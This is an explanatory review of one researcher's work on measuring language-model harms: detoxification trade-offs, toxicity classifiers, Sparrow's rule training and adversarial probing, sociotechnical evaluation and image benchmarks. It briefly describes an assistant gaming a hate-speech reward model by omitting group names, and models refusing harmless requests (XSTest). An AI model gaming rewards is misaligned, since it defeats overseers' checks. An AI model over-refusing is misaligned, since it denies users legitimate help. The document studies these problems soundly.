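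The 2022 version also describes the method in more detail. The team held workshops to identify possible risks, then used a literature review to fill gaps. A weakness of this method is that the participants were DeepMind researchers, a few of whom also had university posts. The 2021 report says that people from affected groups are often the ones who can recognise a harmful stereotype, but it leaves work with outside communities for the future.

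The categories also overlap. A scam chatbot that wins someone's trust and extracts their bank details belongs under malicious uses, information hazards and human–computer interaction. Later researchers have divided harms differently. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) groups them by whether they affect individuals, society or the living environment. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive taxonomy for language models. Many taxonomies of harms now exist, as shown by a web page from the research institute Ai2, *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*.

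### The side effects of making a model less toxic

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods for reducing toxic text work and what else they change in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Hendricks is one of the ten authors, but not one of the six who share equal credit for the study.

The study relied on the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates how likely people are to find a comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The team trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on web pages and tried three methods:

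- A training filter removes web pages with high toxicity scores before training. The strictest version kept only 22% of the pages.
- An output filter generates up to four continuations of a text and returns the first one that a different classifier rates as very unlikely to be toxic. If none passes, it returns the one with the lowest score.
- A steering method called PPLM changes the model's internal activity as it writes, to make toxic text less likely.

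The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continued each opening 25 times, and the team counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Model | After toxic openings (%) | After non-toxic openings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87 | 44 |
| Strictest training filter | 41 | 17 |
| Output filter | 31 | 5 |
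| Both filters | 8 | 1 |

By this measure, the two filters together had nearly solved the problem. Human raters agreed that the models had become less toxic on average, but they often disagreed with the classifier about texts that still scored high. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that the classifier rated probably toxic were harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

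For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 20 harmless ones. About 82% of its flags are correct. If an intervention leaves only 10 toxic texts, the classifier might flag 9 of them and still about 20 harmless ones. Only 31% of its flags would then be correct, although the classifier has not changed. Trying to lower the score further would mostly remove harmless text.

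The filters also made the model worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. Without filtering, its loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering the training data raised both losses, but the loss for women rose more. Of the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the model already predicted less well, than on tweets in white-aligned English.

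Another group had published a similar result that April. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification made models worse at predicting harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities or used African-American English. The agreement matters because the DeepMind study trained only fairly small models, all in English.

Loss can also hide bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts any given text of *n* tokens with a probability of at least *a*, it can raise the loss per token by no more than −ln(*a*)/*n*. For example, a filter that blocked 99% of 500-token texts about women would barely change the loss on them, raising it by at most 0.009 per token.

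### Why an online comment classifier fits poorly

DeepMind used the same classifier on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that larger versions produced more toxic text when given toxic prompts. Without a prompt, toxicity was low at every size. When the team added instructions for a polite conversation, toxicity no longer rose with size, so the results depended as much on how the team used the model as on the model itself.

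In her talk, Hendricks used the Gopher tests to show what can go wrong when researchers use a classifier in a new setting. The classifier, the Perspective API, was trained on online comments and meant to help human moderators. Gopher can write in the style of a novel or an encyclopedia, and developers can use it for many purposes. The books in Gopher's training data had a higher average toxicity score than the news or Wikipedia text, but the score alone can't establish whether books contain more abuse or the classifier misreads fiction.

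Gopher's bias tests were also sensitive to small choices in their design. The team measured how likely male and female words were after phrases such as "The nurse was a". Changing "was" to "is" or using a different list of gendered words altered the measured bias. The team found no consistent relation between bias and model size.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) repeated some of these tests on Chinchilla, a smaller model that performed better than Gopher on most tasks. The 25,000 texts that Chinchilla wrote without a prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher. The paper calls the difference negligible, but its conclusion describes Chinchilla as apparently less affected by bias and toxicity, which the toxicity scores don't support. A test of whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to provides better evidence on gender bias.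 When the right answer went against a job stereotype, accuracy rose from 66.7% with Gopher to 76.7% with Chinchilla for female pronouns, but only from 59.2% to 62.5% for male ones.

Meta's language model report, *LLaMA* (2023), found that toxicity did increase with size among its models. It suggested that comparing Gopher with Chinchilla may not have shown this because the two models belong to different families. It also warned that standard benchmarks of this kind are not enough to understand a model's risks.

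### Six characteristics of harmful text

In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) turned these problems into advice for people who design benchmarks, listing six things to settle before measuring a harm. An invented example shows how they work. A company uses a language model to summarise job applications, and the model writes of one applicant, "As a mother of two, she may prefer a less demanding role."

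| Characteristic | What to settle | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | What real effect on people is the test meant to capture? | Stereotyping mothers as less committed to work |
| Representational harm, allocational harm and capability fairness | Does the text demean people, affect who gets a job or service, or show that the model works less well for some groups? | The sentence is a representational harm. If she loses an interview, there is also an allocational harm. Less accurate summaries for women would be a capability problem. |
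| Instance or distributional harm | Is one output harmful, or only the pattern? | This sentence is harmful by itself. Mentioning children only in women's summaries would be a distributional harm. |
| Context | What is the surrounding text, the use and the culture? | The same words could be harmless as a character's opinion in a novel |
| Harm recipient | Who suffers: the subject, the reader, the apparent author or society? | The applicant, who may never see the summary |
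| Demographic groups | Which groups matter, and how does language refer to them? | Women and parents. People write "working mother" more often than "working father", which complicates a direct comparison. |

A toxicity classifier would probably score this sentence low because it is polite and unlikely to drive anyone out of a discussion. The Perspective API is designed to protect readers, while many language model benchmarks aim to protect the people a text describes.

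Rauh and colleagues used the characteristics to compare 17 existing benchmarks. All were in English, only four tested for instance harms, and none directly measured allocational harm. Most used short texts, which can mislead when they leave out context. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher writes about launching experiments with a bug in them, then adds "They should all be killed," which sounds violent only if the previous sentence is missing.

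The paper offers the characteristics as a guide rather than a checklist, and leaves out how severe or frequent a harm is. That is a serious omission for anyone deciding which harm to fix first, because two benchmarks could fit the same descriptions even if one covers mild rudeness and the other covers threats.

### Harm benchmarks in 2026

Newer benchmarks have since narrowed some of the gaps. *TriEval* (2026), a low-cost set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, cites several. ToxiGen covers hateful text that contains no obvious slur, and BiasAsker tests chatbots for bias in conversation. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones, a problem similar to the overfiltering that Welbl and colleagues found in 2021.

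Allocational harm is harder to benchmark. A test can score the summary of the job application, but finding out whether the applicant lost an interview requires tracking what the recruiter did with the summary.

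## What has she done on dialogue agents, AI assistants and safety evaluation?

The advice in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* was hard to apply to a general-purpose model like Gopher, because nobody could predict who would read its output or in what setting. In her 2023 talk, Hendricks gave this as a reason for studying Sparrow, a narrower system. Sparrow is a dialogue agent, a language model adapted to hold a conversation, and was built to answer factual questions and follow-ups. The team therefore knew that its output would appear in a conversation of about 20 turns, and that a bad answer might harm the user or the people it described.

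### How Sparrow learned its rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote a sample conversation between a user and a well-behaved agent and put it before every new question. Chinchilla then replied in the same manner without further training. A second sample conversation had two extra participants, one that wrote a search query and one that supplied a passage from Google's results. The agent could use the passage in its answer, and the user saw it too.

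The team then wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." The prompted Chinchilla seldom wrote harmful text unless someone provoked it, so the team had few failures to learn from and took most of its ideas from published research on harmful language. It also consulted a legal expert at DeepMind on medical, legal and financial advice. Each rule had to be short and make sense by itself, because paid participants would have to apply it quickly.

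In her talk, Hendricks illustrates the process with a rule that forbids the agent to claim that it has a body or can move around. A participant sees the rule and tries to make the agent break it, for instance by asking how many legs it has. If the agent says it has two, the participant marks the rule as broken. In a separate task, people choose the best of several replies. If the question is how many legs an octopus has, one reply might be "eight" and another might tell the user to look it up.

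These judgements train two kinds of reward model, whose scores stand in for human opinion in later training. The preference model scores each reply so that the differences between scores predict which reply people would choose. The rule model takes a conversation and one rule as input and estimates the probability that the agent broke the rule. The conversation about legs becomes a training example with the answer "yes" for the body rule. Since the rule is part of the input, one model can cover all 23 rules.

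Reinforcement learning then trains Sparrow to write higher-scoring replies. Each round begins with an unfinished conversation, drawn from a set of real questions, conversations with participants, hostile questions that Chinchilla generated, or sessions in which Sparrow wrote both sides. Sparrow writes the next reply and receives a reward that combines the preference score with the average rule score. A penalty for moving too far from the original language model stops it from settling on a single high-scoring reply. The team repeated the human tests on improved versions and trained on the new results.

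When Sparrow answers a user, it also compares eight candidate replies, four written without a search and four with search results. It picks the one with the highest value of

[e^*P* / (e^*P* + e^*A*)] × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where *P* is the reply's preference score, *A* is the average preference score and each *r* is the estimated probability that the reply follows one rule. The second factor is a geometric mean, which dilutes a single violation when there are many rules. Suppose a reply has only a 1% chance of following one rule but is certain to follow the other 22. It keeps 82% of its score. If its preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.60, which beats the 0.50 of an average reply that breaks no rule. A popular reply can therefore win even when the rule model is almost sure that it breaks a rule.

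### What the rules achieved and what they cost

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a prompted Chinchilla that always searched. A supported answer could still be false, since the team did not check whether the sources were reliable. In a small separate check, team members rated 63% of Sparrow's answers fully true, compared with 44% for prompted Chinchilla without search.

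The 8% is an average, and training did not help with every rule. Sparrow was no better than the baselines at avoiding stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes. Sparrow could often find a web page, such as a forum post, that supported a bad answer. The team had collected less data on upsetting subjects to protect the participants. Many of the people who chose between replies had never seen the rules, so they may have chosen answers that broke them.

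The team also tested whether 23 specific rules were useful enough to justify their added complexity over one general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, people tried to get the agent to break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to get it to break the general one. Other raters then judged every conversation again.

| Measure | Specific rules | One general rule |
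|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Classifier accuracy with all the training data (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier accuracy with half the training data (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen harmful conversation as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one. The classifier that used specific rules did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Needing less data matters when someone must read or provoke abuse for each example. Specific rules also directed people to problems they would otherwise have overlooked, such as financial advice. The general rule was still useful, since at least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at it turned up harms that no specific rule covered.

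All the rules were about instance harms, which a rater can recognise in a single conversation. To look for distributional harms, the team used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions are ambiguous. For example, a text might mention an old man and a young man but not which of them forgot an appointment, so the right answer is "I don't know". The bias score runs from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it. On ambiguous questions, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

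Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often and instead giving unsupported answers that matched the stereotype. In the talk, Hendricks said only that there was "some evidence" that reducing instance harms increases distributional ones. Even that may overstate the rules' effect, because the same training also rewarded replies that people preferred, and people may well prefer a definite answer to "I don't know".

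Of the large projects Hendricks worked on, her role is clearest in Sparrow, because the paper has a contribution statement. It names her, Geoffrey Irving and Nat McAleese as the project's supervisors. She also worked on the evaluations, the analysis of distributional bias, the ethics of data collection, the choice of rules and the writing. The statement does not list her among the people who built the model, its search function or its reward models.

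### Testing more than the model's output

Hendricks concluded the talk by saying that rigorous measurement is the hardest part, and the Sparrow results fit that view. The 8% depended on which rules the team tested and on how determined the participants were. The participants were native English speakers in the UK, who might miss an insult that would be obvious elsewhere. Her proposals for improving measurement included having people and AI systems judge outputs together, choosing test items more efficiently and working out what a broad idea such as "representation" means in a test.

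Five months later, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed testing AI systems together with their users and their effects on society. Hendricks is fifth of the 13 authors. The approach comes partly from safety engineering, where researchers learned that checking every component separately does not make a complicated system safe. The framework has three layers, which the team illustrates with misinformation:

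| Layer | What researchers study | Question about misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data and its outputs | How often does the system produce false statements? |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Do users believe the false statements? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Does widespread use damage trust in shared sources of news? |

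Two products built on the same model could get the same result at the first layer and very different results at the second. For example, a false statement about a drug dose may do little harm if a pharmacist reads it, but a worried parent might act on it. Nearly all the tests Hendricks had worked on before, from CHAIR to the toxicity studies, belong to the first layer.

The team then collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to October 2023 and found three gaps. Some risks, such as privacy leaks or harm to people's autonomy, had few tests or none. Most tests assessed only the capability layer. Three-quarters of the tests covered only text output, four covered audio, and none covered video. Coverage was narrow even for the better-studied risks. Of 83 evaluations of representational harm, 60 dealt only with text, and 17% of the 83 covered bias about occupations and two genders.

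Combining media can also create harms that neither part has alone. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a photograph of a skunk but could be harassment under a photograph of a group of people. The survey's method obscures part of this problem because it sorted tests only by output, so a test in which a model writes about a photograph counts as text.

The second and third layers are slower and more expensive to study, and some effects appear only after release, when the system is harder to change. Weidinger and colleagues discussed this dilemma in their April 2024 report on safety testing at Google DeepMind. They separated tests that developers use to improve a model from tests with hidden prompts that inform the decision to release it. Hidden prompts are necessary because public benchmarks become less reliable as their questions enter the training data.

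### Two chapters on AI assistants

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as finding and booking a restaurant. Different groups of authors wrote its 20 chapters. Hendricks wrote chapter 3, on the technology, with Verena Rieser, and is third of ten authors on chapter 19, on evaluation.

Chapter 3 describes how prompting, human feedback and access to outside tools can turn a language model into an assistant, and why the human feedback can mislead. If a reward model for hate speech learns that hateful text usually names a social group, an assistant can earn a good score by writing hateful text that leaves the name out. Raters also disagree, and developers often combine their ratings into one supposedly correct answer, which can erase a minority's view of what is offensive.

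Hendricks and Rieser also point out that static benchmarks do not always predict which system people will prefer in conversation. Older dialogue systems, such as restaurant booking agents, were usually tested with real users. Hendricks and Rieser want more direct study of how people use assistants and how assistants affect them.

Chapter 19 applies the three layers to assistants and divides evaluation into choosing a target, turning it into a measurement and deciding what result is good enough. The choice of measurement can change the conclusion. For example, a very persuasive assistant that rarely makes false statements would do well on a count of errors, but could do badly on a test of how many false beliefs its users acquire.

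The chapter also recommends how to divide responsibility for testing. Model developers should test capabilities, product developers should test how people use the product, and public bodies are often best placed to study wider effects. A company that adapts another firm's model for students has to check that the result is safe in education, even if the original developer has already tested the model. The chapter gives no way to enforce these recommendations, and it says that no valid and practical test yet existed for many of the report's concerns.

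### Images that need history or culture

*Century* (Akbulut, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) returns to image description, the subject of Hendricks's first papers. It tests whether multimodal models can describe a sensitive historical image and also explain its context from the image alone.

The team began with four themes (conflict, oppression, discrimination and reform) and searched for related people, events, organisations and places. A knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them, produced 7,385 search terms. Two language models suggested another 1,297 Wikipedia page titles. The team matched these terms and titles to English pages in a collection of 37.8 million Wikipedia image records, then filtered and sampled the results. Of the final 1,500 images, 1,156 came from the knowledge graph, 216 from the language models' suggestions and 128 from Wikipedia's lists of important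 photographs.

To check the selection, the team had 151 people with research experience rate the images, with three ratings for each. Of the images, 90.9% received at least one rating of somewhat sensitive or higher, but only 55.8% reached that level on average. *Century* therefore mixes plainly sensitive images with many whose sensitivity is debatable. The team offers a starter set of 80 images with higher ratings.

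The scoring system draws on more than 20 principles from museums and archives. It divides accuracy, thoroughness and objectivity into seven statements that a rater can agree or disagree with. The table gives the percentage of descriptions whose average rating was "agree" or higher. The first number in each cell comes from automated raters, which scored descriptions of all 1,500 images, and the second from people, who scored a sample based on 63 images.

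| Quality | GPT-4 Omni | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: identifies the subject | 53 / 46 | 44 / 24 | 37 / 20 | 22 / 12 |
| Accuracy: free of factual errors | 42 / – | 30 / – | 20 / – | 19 / – |
| Thoroughness: clear to a beginner | 64 / 55 | 53 / 28 | 39 / 27 | 29 / 20 |
| Thoroughness: suitable summary | 51 / 21 | 44 / 15 | 28 / 20 | 18 / 10 |
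| Objectivity: gives views due weight | 53 / 40 | 46 / 23 | 25 / 17 | 19 / 18 |
| Objectivity: no loaded language | 77 / 37 | 62 / 34 | 44 / 30 | 56 / 29 |
| Objectivity: opinions not stated as facts | 70 / 38 | 52 / 32 | 34 / 26 | 37 / 33 |

GPT-4 Omni did best on every measure, but people agreed that it had identified the subject in fewer than half of its descriptions. Some of the errors were confident and detailed. One description misidentified a photograph of the Syrian town of Hama after the 1982 massacre as Hiroshima after the atomic bomb. Another misidentified a map of sites from the Ethiopian Civil War as a map of the Republic of Texas in 1836. As with the hallucinated benches and tables of 2018, the model may have filled a gap with something more common in its training data. The Hama error is much more serious than a wrong bench because it replaces one atrocity with another.

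People gave lower scores than the automated raters in every comparison, although the two groups judged different samples. The automated raters also disagreed with each other. When six models rated the sensitivity of the *Century* images, GPT-4 Turbo rated 48.8% of them "somewhat sensitive" or higher, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 91.7% that way. Every automated rater favoured GPT-4 Omni's descriptions, and the team found no consistent tendency for models to favour their own answers. Answer length appeared to affect some scores. The ranking of the four models is thus more reliable than the percentages, which could change greatly if a developer switched from one automated rater to another.

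Some scores may also be low because the task was impossible. One image shows a modern monastery because a battle once took place there, and a model can't be expected to infer the battle from the building. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend testing with and without background information. They also acknowledge that museum standards may conflict with the wishes of people whose history an image shows. A persecuted community might want a caption to condemn an atrocity, while the scoring system could penalize the condemnation as loaded language. All four models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

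Hendricks also co-wrote two benchmarks about culture with Aishwarya Agrawal and others. CulturalVQA (2024) tests whether multimodal models can answer questions about things like food, clothing and rituals in photographs from different countries. CulturalFrames (2025) tests image-generating models, which missed people's cultural expectations 44% of the time on average. Some of those expectations are not stated in the written request, so checking that an image contains every requested object would not detect the failure to meet them.
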